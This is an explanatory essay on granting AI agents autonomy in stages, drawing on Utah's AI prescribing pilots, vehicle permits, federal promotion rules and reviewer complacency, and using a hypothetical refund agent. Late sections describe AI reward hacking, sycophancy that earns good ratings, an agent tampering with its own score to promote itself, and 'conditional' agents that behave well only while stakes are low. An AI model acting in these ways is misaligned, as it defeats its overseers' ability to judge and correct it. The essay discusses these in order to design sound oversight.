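In October 2026, Utah expanded AI prescribing beyond refills through an agreement with Nolla Health that allows an AI system to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from approved topical treatments. It must turn away or refer anyone outside its limits, such as pregnant patients and those with severe acne.

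A second agreement allows August AI to renew existing prescriptions, and a third allows Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor exercises for women. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that licensed professionals will review each system's decisions or plans in the first phase. Neither pilot had begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them in early October.

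The table compares Nolla's stages with Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic: refills | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians review before issue** | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 100 patients |
| **Physicians review after issue** | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily reviews, covering 500 patients |
| **Physicians review a sample** | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |
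| **Agreement needed to leave the first stage** | No figure in the signed agreement | At least 95% |

Nolla's system has more responsibility than Doctronic's, yet its first stage is shorter. The state compensates partly through the narrow choice of treatments and partly through stricter conditions. For pilots in which the AI chooses a treatment, the office requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must also never have missed a "hard stop", a condition that should have blocked the prescription. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, the system can no longer act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

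Whether a system meets the 95% bar depends on which measure of agreement counts. Doctronic's results would fail on the measure that gives 91% and pass on the one that gives 97%. The sample size also matters. If Nolla's system made one decision for each of its 100 patients and five led to disagreement, it would just pass, but its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. The office says the necessary record covers "hundreds of cases", which would reduce that uncertainty but is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, so it expects to start above the bar.

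Outside evaluators will have a larger role in the new program. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed master agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health that let them test AI tools and report their findings. If outside physicians repeated the reviews that Doctronic's own staff did, the state could learn how much the 91% figure depends on who does the reviewing.

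Utah can waive only its own rules, and the state says its agreements do not change federal law. A company could therefore meet every condition Utah sets and still need federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Licensing clinical AI

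Utah's agreements are temporary, and each covers a single company and product. Eric Bressman, a physician, has proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which regulators would license clinical AI much as they license human clinicians.

Utah is considering licensing AI systems in a similar way to physicians. Slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board list "physician licensure" as one of four possible long-term models. Under this model, the US Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. The other three models are permanent supervision by a physician, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout the system's life.

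A medical residency is a good comparison for a graduated scheme, because young doctors also begin under supervision and gain independence. A graduated scheme would also let the regulator restrict or withdraw permission after launch, which a single test before launch does not.

A doctor's licence covers one person, who sees a limited number of patients and changes slowly. One AI system can treat thousands of people at once, so the same mistake can reach all of them before a complaint gets to the licensing division. Its developer can also replace the model overnight, and the state would have to decide whether the old licence covered the new version. A licence for an AI system would therefore need limits on how many patients it treats and rules for updates, which doctors' licences don't have.

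The proposal also leaves open how long a digital residency should last. The length of a human residency is a poor guide, for the same reason that a learner driver's holding period is. For 90-day renewals, the digital residency would have to last at least several months, because a poor decision may not visibly harm the patient until they have taken the medicine for some time.

### California's permits for automated vehicles

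California's April 2026 rules for automated vehicles require a manufacturer to get a permit for each of three phases: testing with a safety driver on board, testing without one, and deployment to the public. In each test phase, the manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 miles with heavy ones before it can move to the next phase.

A light vehicle design can therefore reach the public after 100,000 test miles, which is too few to show much about its death rate. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, a fleet with the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used would have a 99.9% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a fleet a hundred times as deadly would still have a 90% chance. If no deaths occur in 100,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's death rate is about 2,750 times the human rate.

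The mileage requirements are too low to test safety even on more common events such as reported crashes, for which Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles are needed. The light-vehicle requirement is a sixteenth of that, and the heavy-vehicle total is a million miles.

The requirement can still screen out bad systems. A vehicle that caused a collision every 10,000 miles on average would have less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. The test also gives the manufacturer practice in running a fleet and lets the regulator see how the company handles problems. It can be short, though, since Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours.

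California also requires a *safety case*, which has to provide the main argument for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. For an automated vehicle, the evidence can come from simulations, closed-track tests, engineering analysis and experience on the road. The safety case can therefore cover situations that a fleet might not encounter in 100,000 miles of ordinary driving, such as a child running into the road at night.

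Confidence bootstrapping shows how the two requirements can work together. Suppose the safety case justifies the 80% prior confidence from the earlier test-car example, and the regulator wants the same 90% chance of avoiding a mishap. Only the driverless miles closely resemble deployment, so 50,000 of them without a mishap would support another 150,000. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 15 days.

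The 80% in this example is hard to establish because it has to come almost entirely from the safety case, which the manufacturer writes. The regulator needs enough expertise to find the weak points in that argument, even though the manufacturer knows the vehicle far better. A mileage total is easier to check, but it can't make up for a poor safety case.

California's permits also depend on the vehicle staying much the same. A manufacturer that modifies the vehicle in certain listed ways must have its permit amended before the permit covers the new version.

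### Singapore's guidance on AI agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers software agents, the focus of most graduated autonomy schemes. It recommends expanding their use gradually. An organisation can begin with experienced users, a restricted set of trusted tools, and internal systems where mistakes do less damage. The framework also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

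The framework sets no minimum number of tasks, waiting period or pass mark. One reason may be that it covers agents doing very different work, and no single number would suit both an agent that sorts internal documents and one that pays customers. Utah could choose 250 prescriptions because it was dealing with one task and one company, although it gave no calculation for the figure.

Only some of the steps suggested in Singapore's guidance, such as adding tools, widen an agent's permissions. Adding users is a form of staged release. A shop that followed the guidance would still have to decide how many correct refunds the agent must complete before it could issue one alone, and who should make that decision.

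## Should promotion be automatic or based on merit?

Suppose the refund agent has been drafting decisions for a month, and the shop must decide whether it may issue small refunds without approval. The shop could use any of four rules:

1. The agent moves up after 30 days, whatever its results.
2. A program promotes the agent if at least 95% of a set of 200 drafts were correct.
3. The head of customer service reads a sample of the agent's work and decides.
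4. The agent needs both the 30 days and the 95% score, and then the head of customer service decides. She can refuse the promotion, but she can't waive the other two conditions.

| Rule | Cost | Predictability | Openness to gaming | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time alone** | Almost none | Complete, since everyone knows the date | Low, though a team can run out the clock with an idle agent | Promotes an unsound agent that has served its time |
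| **Automatic score** | Setting up and checking the measure, then little | High, if the shop fixes the bar and test date in advance | High, since a team can send the agent easy claims | Misses whatever the score leaves out |
| **Reviewer's judgement** | Several hours of skilled work per decision | Low, since two reviewers may disagree | Open to lobbying and a good presentation | Approves too readily |
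| **Hybrid** | The highest, since the shop pays for all three | The earliest date is known but the outcome isn't | Lower, since a team must get past both the score and the reviewer | Holds back sound agents |

### When is a promotion worth the risk?

Let p be the probability that the agent is sound, meaning that it will work acceptably at the higher tier. Promoting a sound agent brings a gain G, and promoting an unsound one brings a loss L. Promotion pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which gives

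p > L / (L + G)

If the employee spends two minutes approving each refund, promotion saves 40 hours a month, worth $1,000 at $25 an hour. If an unsound agent would pay out $20,000 to fraudsters before anyone noticed, L is twenty times G, and p must exceed 20/21, or about 95%.

This 95% is the probability that the agent is sound, given everything the shop knows. It is unrelated to the 95% accuracy that several schemes require, and an agent that gets 95% of its drafts right could be sound or unsound.

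Holding back a sound agent may have costs that G leaves out, such as customers who shop elsewhere because approval takes a day. If H is that cost, the condition becomes

p > L / (L + G + H)

With H at $1,000 a month, the required probability falls to 91%.

The shop can also wait a month and decide again, but waiting helps only if the extra month would expose an unsound agent. Let d be the chance that it would, and leave H aside. If the shop will promote the agent anyway unless something goes wrong, promoting now is better than waiting when

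p > dL / (dL + G)

If the month includes only routine claims and d is 10%, the figure is 67%. An agent with a 70% chance of being sound is still a bad candidate for promotion, but another month of the same evidence would not be worth collecting. The shop should therefore find a harder test or leave the agent at its current permission level.

The rules differ in how much they raise p. Suppose that four in five agents at this stage are sound and get 97% of drafts right, while the rest are unsound and get 90% right. With the pass rates calculated earlier for a 95% bar, the results are:

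| Rule | Unsound agents promoted | Chance that a promoted agent is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, no test | 100% | 80% |
| Best of 12 windows of 50 drafts | 76% | 84% |
| One window of 50 drafts | 11% | 97% |
| One window of 200 drafts | 0.8% | 99.8% |

Promotion based on time alone falls well short of 95%, and so does promotion based on a score that the shop keeps checking until the agent passes. Promotion based on a single test of 200 drafts easily exceeds 95%.

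The score works well here because the unsound agents make more ordinary mistakes. Suppose instead that the unsound agents get 97% of drafts right, like the sound ones, but believe forged letters from couriers. Few customers send forged letters, so the unsound agents pass the test as often as the sound ones, and p stays at 80%. A reviewer who thinks of forgery can test the agent with forged letters. If she approves 98% of sound agents, she must reject about four in five unsound ones to bring p above 95%.

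### The case for automatic rules

Automatic rules are easy to run, treat every candidate alike, and leave less to argue about. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1988) calls attempts to sway a manager's decision "influence activities". Employees who want a promotion may spend time making their case instead of working. Milgrom argues that a firm can therefore gain by limiting a manager's discretion, even though a fixed rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The argument is strongest when a decision matters a lot to employees but makes little difference to the firm.

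People may lobby for the refund agent's promotion, though the agent itself probably won't. Its supplier may earn more when the agent handles more refunds alone, and a department with a backlog will want the extra capacity. Under a fixed rule, they can't win an exception by pleading. They can still argue about what the rule should require, but only once rather than at every promotion.

The argument is weaker for dangerous permissions. When L is twenty times G, a wrong promotion matters a great deal to the shop, so a better decision may be worth some lobbying.

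Wikipedia promotes accounts automatically, without judging the quality of their edits, where mistakes do little harm. According to its *User access levels* page, an account on the English-language site usually becomes "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits. It can then create articles directly and edit lightly protected pages. After 30 days and 500 edits, it becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit pages on some of the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict.

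Because Wikipedia's software grants the extended confirmed right automatically, some people make hundreds of trivial edits to reach the required 500. Wikipedia's guideline *Gaming the system* treats this as an abuse, and an administrator can withdraw the right from an account that does it. In several AI schemes, by contrast, a person promotes the agent and software demotes it.

This arrangement suits Wikipedia because anyone can see a bad edit and undo it, usually in a few clicks. The community decides who gets more powerful roles, such as administrator. A refund is harder to reverse than an edit, and an agent can complete tasks much faster than a person can. If 500 refunds were the shop's only requirement, a team could meet it in an afternoon with one-dollar test claims.

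### A merit test that almost everyone passes

US federal pay combines a waiting period with a merit test. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has grades of increasing responsibility and ten pay steps within each grade. *Within-Grade Increases*, a fact sheet from the Office of Personnel Management (the government's personnel agency), gives the rules for moving up a step. An employee waits 52 weeks for each of the first three increases, 104 weeks for each of the next three and 156 weeks for each of the last three, so going from the bottom step to the top takes 18 years. The employee's latest performance rating must also be at least "Fully Successful", level 3 of 5.

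In practice, this hybrid rule is close to promotion by time alone. MSPB's *Determining an Acceptable Level of Competence for Step Increases* (2021), a study by the board that hears federal employees' appeals, counted about 6,000 refusals in 4.1 million decisions (0.146%) between fiscal years 2012 and 2018. FEDweek's *Plan to stretch out within grade raises would add year to wait* reports that the White House had already complained in budget documents that agencies paid the increases in 99.7% of cases, and that OPM called them "time-based pay progression".

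Supervisors seem to think more employees do unacceptable work than the low refusal rate would suggest. In a 2016 survey, 27% of supervisors said they had at least one employee below an acceptable level. MSPB estimates that if each supervisor had ten employees, at least one decision in 40 should be a refusal, about 17 times the actual rate. The comparison is rough because supervisors used their own definitions of "acceptable".

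The refusal rate varies a lot with the type of work and the design of the rating system:

- Supervisors refused 3.68% of increases for patent examiners, about 25 times the average. MSPB finds more refusals in jobs made up of separate cases, where speed and quantity are easy to measure.
- In rating systems with a level 2, between "unacceptable" and "fully successful", supervisors refused 0.207% of increases. In systems without it, they refused 0.049%. MSPB suggests that without a level 2, a supervisor has no suitable rating for someone who should keep the job but not get the raise.
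- One department's component refused nearly 3%. It had case work, five rating levels, and a five-page memo explaining which period of work to assess and how.

MSPB cautions that these associations don't prove cause, but they suggest people are more willing to refuse when they have clear measurements and a moderate way to say no. The refund agent's work resembles patent examining because every claim is a separate case with a result. The shop could also give its reviewer a middle option, such as "stay at this tier and test again in a month", so she doesn't have to choose between promoting the agent and scrapping it.

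The default also matters. A supervisor who thinks an employee falls short has to stop the increase from taking effect. If the refund agent were promoted unless the head of customer service objected, her silence would count as approval. Requiring her signature would make it harder for the agent to be promoted through neglect.

Mistakes under this test also do fairly little harm. An employee who gets an undeserved step receives a little more money but no new authority. When L is small, the formula requires only a low p, and carefully reviewing 4.1 million decisions might cost more than it saved. The federal figures are therefore a poor reason to abandon merit tests for an agent's permissions, but they show how easily a required human decision can become a formality.

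The government has since changed its rating rules. Kupor's *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (2026) announced that OPM would abolish level 2 from 6 August 2026. If MSPB's explanation is right, refusals could become even rarer. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reports that OPM has also capped high ratings at 40% of employees. The cap is a response to what OPM calls grade inflation. E&E News' *Trump admin plans to limit high marks for feds* reports that almost half of federal employees received the highest rating in fiscal 2024. The cap does not make the test for a step increase stricter, because an employee needs only level 3 to pass it.

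Inflated ratings also make it hard to choose among the people at the top. Federal News Network's *Social Security expands performance award eligibility, as other agencies rein in theirs* (2026) describes a centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention where 167 employees had ratings high enough for an extra merit raise. About half of them asked for one, but the centre could award only four, so it used a computer to pick the recipients at random. Lobbying can't affect a random draw, but the ratings no longer separated good work from excellent work. A shop would have the same trouble choosing among ten agents that all scored 100%.

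### The case for merit

Time served is weak evidence of ability, and a rule based on it can hold back good candidates. The Office of Personnel Management made this argument against a separate federal rule, time-in-grade, which required most General Schedule employees to spend 52 weeks in one grade before promotion to the next. A higher grade brings more responsible work, so grades are a closer parallel to an agent's tiers than pay steps are.

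The 52-week wait had little to do with how long people take to learn a job. OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) traces it to a 1950 law that Congress passed during the Korean War to avoid a permanent build-up of higher-graded jobs like the one during the Second World War. The law expired in 1978, but the wait remained in regulation. OPM proposed abolishing it in the 1990s and again in 2008, when it issued a final rule but withdrew the rule before it took effect. OPM ended the requirement on 19 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

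OPM argues that the government now has qualification standards for each job, so it no longer needs a waiting period to prevent people from being promoted too fast. It also says the waiting period encouraged a myth that promotion is automatic after a year. A team could make the same mistake with an AI agent by treating the end of a 30-day minimum as its promotion date.

OPM has removed the waiting period, but the change may be smaller than it sounds. Many employees will still need a year of relevant experience to qualify for the next grade, which is something like a requirement for exposure. They may gain that experience outside their current job or, in some cases, substitute education.

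OPM's evidence that promotions won't speed up too much comes partly from China Lake, a trial of a federal pay system without the waiting rule. Employees there moved up more slowly than those on the General Schedule, at least at first. But agencies in such trials often set their own waiting rules. OPM also doesn't compare how people promoted early and late performed afterwards, which would be the best evidence on whether the year's wait was useful.

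The main objection to the 2008 rule was that managers would abuse their new freedom, according to *Elimination of Time-in-Grade Requirement*, a legal summary of the rule. Tarquinii (2026), a former federal personnel chief, argues in *OPM is ending a promotion rule* that managers must now watch more closely who gets the assignments and experience that make someone competitive for promotion.

An agent's record depends on its assignments too. If the shop sends the refund agent only claims for late parcels with complete tracking, the agent will look better than one that also handles disputed deliveries. A merit rule should fix the mix of claims before the test starts, or require that claims be drawn at random from all those that come in.

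### When success doesn't carry over

Even an accurate measure of performance in one role can be a poor guide to performance in the next. The "Peter principle" is the idea that organisations keep promoting people who do well until they reach a job they can't do.

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2018) tested the idea on salespeople who became managers. The data came from software that firms use to track sales, and included each worker's sales, who worked for whom, and how often colleagues shared a sale. The working paper covered more than 53,000 workers at 214 firms, and about 1,500 of those workers became managers (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2018). The published version used 131 firms (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019). Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019) reports that this sample had 38,843 workers and 1,553 promotions.

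In the working paper, a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 14% more likely, in relative terms, to become a manager. About 2.8% of the workers in the sample became managers, and 14% more than that is about 3.2%.

The best salespeople turned out to be worse managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) reports that strong sales before promotion were associated with a fall in sales among the new manager's subordinates. In the working paper it summarises, a new manager with twice the earlier sales was associated with a fall of about 7.5%.

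A record of joint sales was a better sign of a good manager than high individual sales. Quartz's *Your hotshot coworker would be a terrible boss, and research proves it* reports that people who often teamed up with colleagues were rarely top sellers, but that sales rose 30% under managers who had made twice as many joint sales.

The findings suggest that firms require less management ability from their best sellers when deciding whom to promote. They don't mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager, because the study could observe only the managers whom firms chose to promote. A mediocre seller who wins promotion has probably impressed someone in another way, while a top seller may win it on sales alone.

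Firms may also have good reasons for doing this. Benson and colleagues suggest that either firms are choosing badly, or the hope of promotion makes everyone sell enough to cover the cost of some poor managers. The paper mentions avoiding "costly politicking" as another possible benefit, since sales figures are hard to dispute, and this is also Milgrom's argument for fixed rules.

The incentive explanation mostly disappears for an AI agent. Shajari points out that agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives as employees do. The shop therefore has no need to reward the refund agent for good drafts, and it can choose whichever measure best predicts work at the next tier. (The people who build the agent do respond to incentives, so they may still tune it to the measure.)

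The refund agent's next tier requires knowing when to ask for help, which drafting barely tests. Suppose agent A gets 97% of its drafts right but never marks one as doubtful, while agent B gets 95% right and marks four out of five of its wrong drafts as doubtful. A is the better agent while an employee checks every draft, so a rule that promotes on accuracy would pick A. But B is the better choice for promotion, because the employee would then see only the doubtful cases. In 1,000 claims, A would make 30 wrong decisions that nobody checks, while B would make 10, having passed its other 40 errors to the employee.

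B has a drawback too, because it may mark many correct drafts as doubtful. The shop should compare the time the employee spends on those drafts with the money saved on wrong refunds.

### How doctors decide to trust a trainee

Doctors traditionally trained for a fixed number of years. Under competency-based training, they advance when supervisors judge them ready for particular tasks in their next role.

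*Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (ten Cate, 2013) describes how supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee needs for each unit of work, such as managing a routine delivery. The trainee may only observe at first, then act with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, then without supervision, and may finally supervise others. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether the trainee can safely do the task with less help next time, which a grade for past work doesn't show.

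Supervisors consider more than skill when they judge whether a medical trainee is ready to work independently. *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008), which drew on interviews and observations in Canadian hospitals, found that supervisors looked at four things: knowledge and skill, awareness of one's limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness. Agents A and B differ in their awareness of their limits. Truthfulness also has a counterpart in agents, since the shop can check whether an agent's stated reasons match the evidence in the claim.

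Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors relied on how trainees talked about a case. A trainee who presents a case fluently has probably understood it, but this habit would be risky with a language model, which can write a fluent explanation for a wrong decision. A reviewer should check the agent's claims against the courier's records instead of judging how well they read.

Promotion by competence can save time. *Eight-year outcomes of a competency-based residency training program in orthopedic surgery* (Nousiainen, Mironova and colleagues, 2018) describes a Toronto programme that let trainees advance once they had mastered each module. Some finished in four years instead of the usual five, but supervisors had to assess trainees much more often. It is unclear from one programme how well the approach works elsewhere, and most systems still give time in training some role. Canada's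 national reform, Competence by Design, began in 2017 and divides specialist training into stages. A committee reviews each trainee's assessments before promotion, but programmes still plan around an expected length of training.

Supervisors also find it hard to refuse a promotion. For *Failure to Fail* (2005), Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed clinical supervisors about why they passed trainees whose work worried them. The supervisors lacked documentation, didn't know what to document, expected an appeal, or had no remedial training to offer. These reasons closely match the MSPB's finding that refusals were more common in organisations with clear measures and written guidance. A company can address most of these problems before the first review by logging the agent's errors as they happen, writing down what would justify a refusal, and planning what the agent does next if it fails the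 review.

### Why promotion needs a person when demotion doesn't

Several AI schemes treat promotion and demotion differently. In Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice, the system automatically withdraws a skill's autonomy when quality falls, but the agent can't get it back until it meets the promotion formula again and a person gives a new authorisation.

The costs of error largely explain why demotion can be automatic but promotion should involve a person. If an alarm demotes a sound agent by mistake, the shop loses up to $1,000 in a month of unnecessary checking. If the shop ignores a true alarm, it loses $20,000. It should therefore act on an alarm even if only one in 15 is true, because the expected saving of $1,333 exceeds the expected cost of $933. A crude program can meet that standard and act at any hour. Evidence for promotion has to be right more than 20 times out of 21, so it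 is worth paying someone to review it.

Security is another reason to require a person's signature for promotion but let demotion be automatic. An agent that can alter its own score could promote itself under an automatic rule. If it tampers with an automatic demotion rule, it may keep permissions it should lose, but it can't gain new ones. Requiring a signature also makes someone accountable for the decision.

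Shajari is more flexible about increasing an agent's authority. Restored evidence can justify restoring authority up to the ceiling, and a policy can require human approval but doesn't have to. Restoring authority automatically may be sensible for small permissions. If the shop suspended automatic refunds because its link to the courier's tracking system broke, a program could lift the suspension once the link worked again, because the agent itself had not become less reliable.

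The usual reply is that a human signature adds little protection if the person signing wants the agent promoted. If a manager has promised savings, every promotion helps them, while the harm from a bad one may come later and fall on another department. Larsen and Moghaddam's plan increases this pressure by measuring how quickly skills reach full autonomy. The within-grade increases show that people can approve almost everything even when they have no commercial motive.

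The shop can reduce the problem by choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the savings, such as the person responsible for fraud losses. It should also record how often she refuses. If one candidate in five is unsound, the chance that 20 in a row are sound is about 1%, so 20 approvals without a refusal would suggest that she is missing unsound candidates. The hybrid rule also helps, because a reviewer under pressure still can't promote an agent whose score is too low.

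## When does a good record mislead?

A hybrid rule gives less protection when an unsound agent has a high score. The reviewer may have missed its errors, or the next tier may involve work that the record doesn't cover. The agent may also score well without doing the job well, or behave well only while little is at stake.

### When the record measures the reviewer

A correction is recorded only when the agent makes an error and a person notices it. Suppose the refund agent gets 6% of its drafts wrong, which is 12 in a window of 200. An employee who catches half of them makes six corrections, so the agent's recorded correction rate is 3%. If the limit is 4%, the agent qualifies for promotion. Six wrong decisions got past the employee in that window, and after promotion all 12 would go through.

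A falling correction rate can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example of the Digital Apprentice formula, the employee corrected 14 refunds in the first window, then 11, 9 and 6. An improving agent would produce those numbers, but so would an agent that makes 14 errors in every window if the employee catches all of them at first and only 6 of the 14 by the fourth window. Both agents would pass the improvement test and meet the 4% limit.

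*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of how people monitor automated systems and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An employee who approves refunds between phone calls is working under these conditions. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

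Software reviewers show a similar pattern with AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents proposed, and finds that reviewers approved more of them as they gained experience. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the rise. But developers updated all four agents during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more because the code got better. The study can't separate that explanation from reviewers becoming less careful with agents, and neither can a team that tracks only its correction rate.

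Some reviewers use shortcuts instead of checking the work. According to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The shop's employee might likewise approve any draft that quotes a tracking number.

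Having another AI model do the checking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial drafts that contained either no defect or one wrong figure, and it could look up the true figures one line at a time. When told that 2% of drafts were defective, it looked up nothing in three cases out of four. With one lookup it caught about a third of the defects, and with nine it caught them all. The experiment covers one model and isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how a reviewer can check less because the work is usually good. The record would then become less informative as the agent improved.

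### Planted errors

To plant errors as Weber and Taneja recommend, the shop could add two false drafts a day to the employee's queue, each with a known mistake, and set its payment software to block them if she approves them. After 20 days she has seen 40. If she caught 20, her estimated catch rate is 50%, and the agent's estimated error rate is

3% / 0.5 = 6%

The 95% interval for her catch rate runs from 34% to 66%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 4.5% and 9%, ignoring chance variation in the number of corrections. That whole range is above the 4% limit, so the shop should refuse the promotion. If it had planted only ten errors and she had caught five, the range would be 3.7% to 16%, and the shop couldn't be sure the agent was over the limit.

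A clean record needs the same adjustment for missed errors. If the employee catches half of all errors, 299 refunds without a correction support only the claim that fewer than 2% are wrong. It takes 598 such refunds to support the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong.

These calculations assume that she catches planted and real errors equally often. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

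The shop would have the same difficulty. Suppose six of the agent's 12 errors are wrong amounts and six are missing fraud checks, and the employee notices only the wrong amounts. If the shop plants only wrong amounts, she catches them all, so her measured catch rate is 100% and the estimated error rate stays at 3%. The shop should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes that were discovered later, such as refunds that customers disputed, and include drafts with a missing step.

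A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the total number of errors without planting any. Suppose two employees separately check the same 200 drafts, each finds six errors, and three of the errors are on both lists. The second employee found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. Her six are therefore about half of the total, so the estimate is 12. If both employees tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. With four errors in common, for example, it would be nine.

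Asking the employee to concentrate harder is a weaker remedy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* criticises this advice for treating attention as a personality trait, and points out that a company's capacity for review doesn't grow when its agents produce more work.

### When the next tier involves different work

Once the refund agent settles claims of up to $100 alone and passes on the rest, its new record contains no large claims. Large claims differ from small ones in more than size. For example, someone might forge a courier's letter to get $2,000 back, but hardly anyone does it for $30. Tomašev and colleagues list ways delegated tasks can differ, including complexity, uncertainty, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much outside information the task requires. Before promoting an agent, a team could go through such a list and note which characteristics of its tasks will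 change.

An average over small and large claims can hide a difference in the agent's accuracy between them. Suppose the agent gets 1% of small claims and 10% of large ones wrong, and 50 of every 1,000 claims are large. Its overall accuracy is about 98.5%. If a mistake costs $50 on a small claim and $1,000 on a large one, then over 1,000 claims the shop loses about $475 to mistakes on small claims and $5,000 to mistakes on large ones.

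An agent that drafts refunds well may still make mistakes when it issues them, even if the claims are the same. If the payment service responds slowly, for example, the agent may assume that the payment failed and send it again, so the customer receives two refunds. Ten thousand good drafts would not reveal this fault, because a draft never reaches the payment service. Strong sales were a similarly poor predictor of how well a salesperson would manage others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI system's suggestions also apply to its autonomous actions, although people often assume they do.

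The remedy is a trial run at the higher tier with the effects held back:

1. The agent receives large claims and the tools it would have after promotion, including the command to pay. Software records each command without carrying it out.
2. An employee decides the same claims without seeing what the agent did, and her decisions take effect.
3. A third person examines each disagreement and decides who was right.

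This tests more than drafting does, because the agent has to decide when to pay, ask for help or stop. A persuasive draft also can't sway the employee, so her inattention doesn't lower the agent's error count.

Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, the shop could treat large refunds as a new skill and run the trial in the sandbox stage. The agent's good record on small refunds would then not count toward permission to make large ones.

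If the shop gets two large claims a day, it needs 30 days to collect the 59 error-free cases that support an error rate below 5%, and 150 days to collect the 299 that support a rate below 1%. Replaying old claims would shorten the trial.

A trial run, like replayed claims, can't show how people respond to the agent, because customers never learn what it decided. The simulated payment service fails only in ways that a programmer thought of. The employee and the agent can also make the same mistake, such as accepting a forged letter, which the log records as agreement.

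### When the agent learns the score

Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a score can fail to measure what it was meant to. In reward misspecification, the designers give the system an imperfect or incomplete objective. In reward hacking, the system exploits a loophole in the measure to score highly while defeating the designers' intent.

Suppose the shop scores its agent by customer satisfaction, one claim in ten is false, and customers are happy whenever they get their money. An agent that pays every claim scores 100%, while one that refuses only the false claims scores 90%, so the rule would promote the worse agent.

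Users have given good ratings to conversations that went against their interests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research showing that sycophantic models take the user's side more often than other people would, and that users prefer and trust them more. It also cites a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In some conversations, users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. A company that promoted agents on such ratings would count these conversations as successes and so reward the wrong behaviour. The study does not show that Claude behaved this way to raise its ratings.

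An agent's score can also overstate its accuracy when the agent has no tendency to exploit loopholes, because its builders select for the score. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of the refund agent's instructions, tests each on 200 drafts and keeps the best. Even if all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 94%, the best will probably score about 97% by luck. That comfortably clears the shop's 95% bar, but on 200 new drafts the same agent would have only about a one-in-three chance of reaching 95%.

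The shop should therefore decide promotions on cases that the team has never seen. It can also pair measures that trade off against each other, such as accuracy and the share of claims the agent settles. An agent can raise its accuracy by passing every difficult claim to an employee, but it will then settle a smaller share. Where possible, the shop should score the outcome, such as whether the parcel was lost, instead of someone's impression of the decision.

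Each of these remedies becomes less effective with use or takes time. The team learns something about the hidden cases from each result the shop announces, and after enough attempts it will have tuned the agent to them as well, so the shop will need new ones. Outcomes are harder to fake than ratings, but the shop learns them late, and sometimes never. If a customer lies successfully about a missing parcel, the shop may permanently record the refund as correct.

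### When good conduct depends on low stakes

Hidden cases and trial runs are much less useful if the agent behaves well only while the stakes are low. An agent is "conditional" if it never fails at the low tier but causes serious harm at a higher one. An agent can be conditional without planning to be, for example if an attacker has tampered with its model or if it has a fault that large sums trigger.

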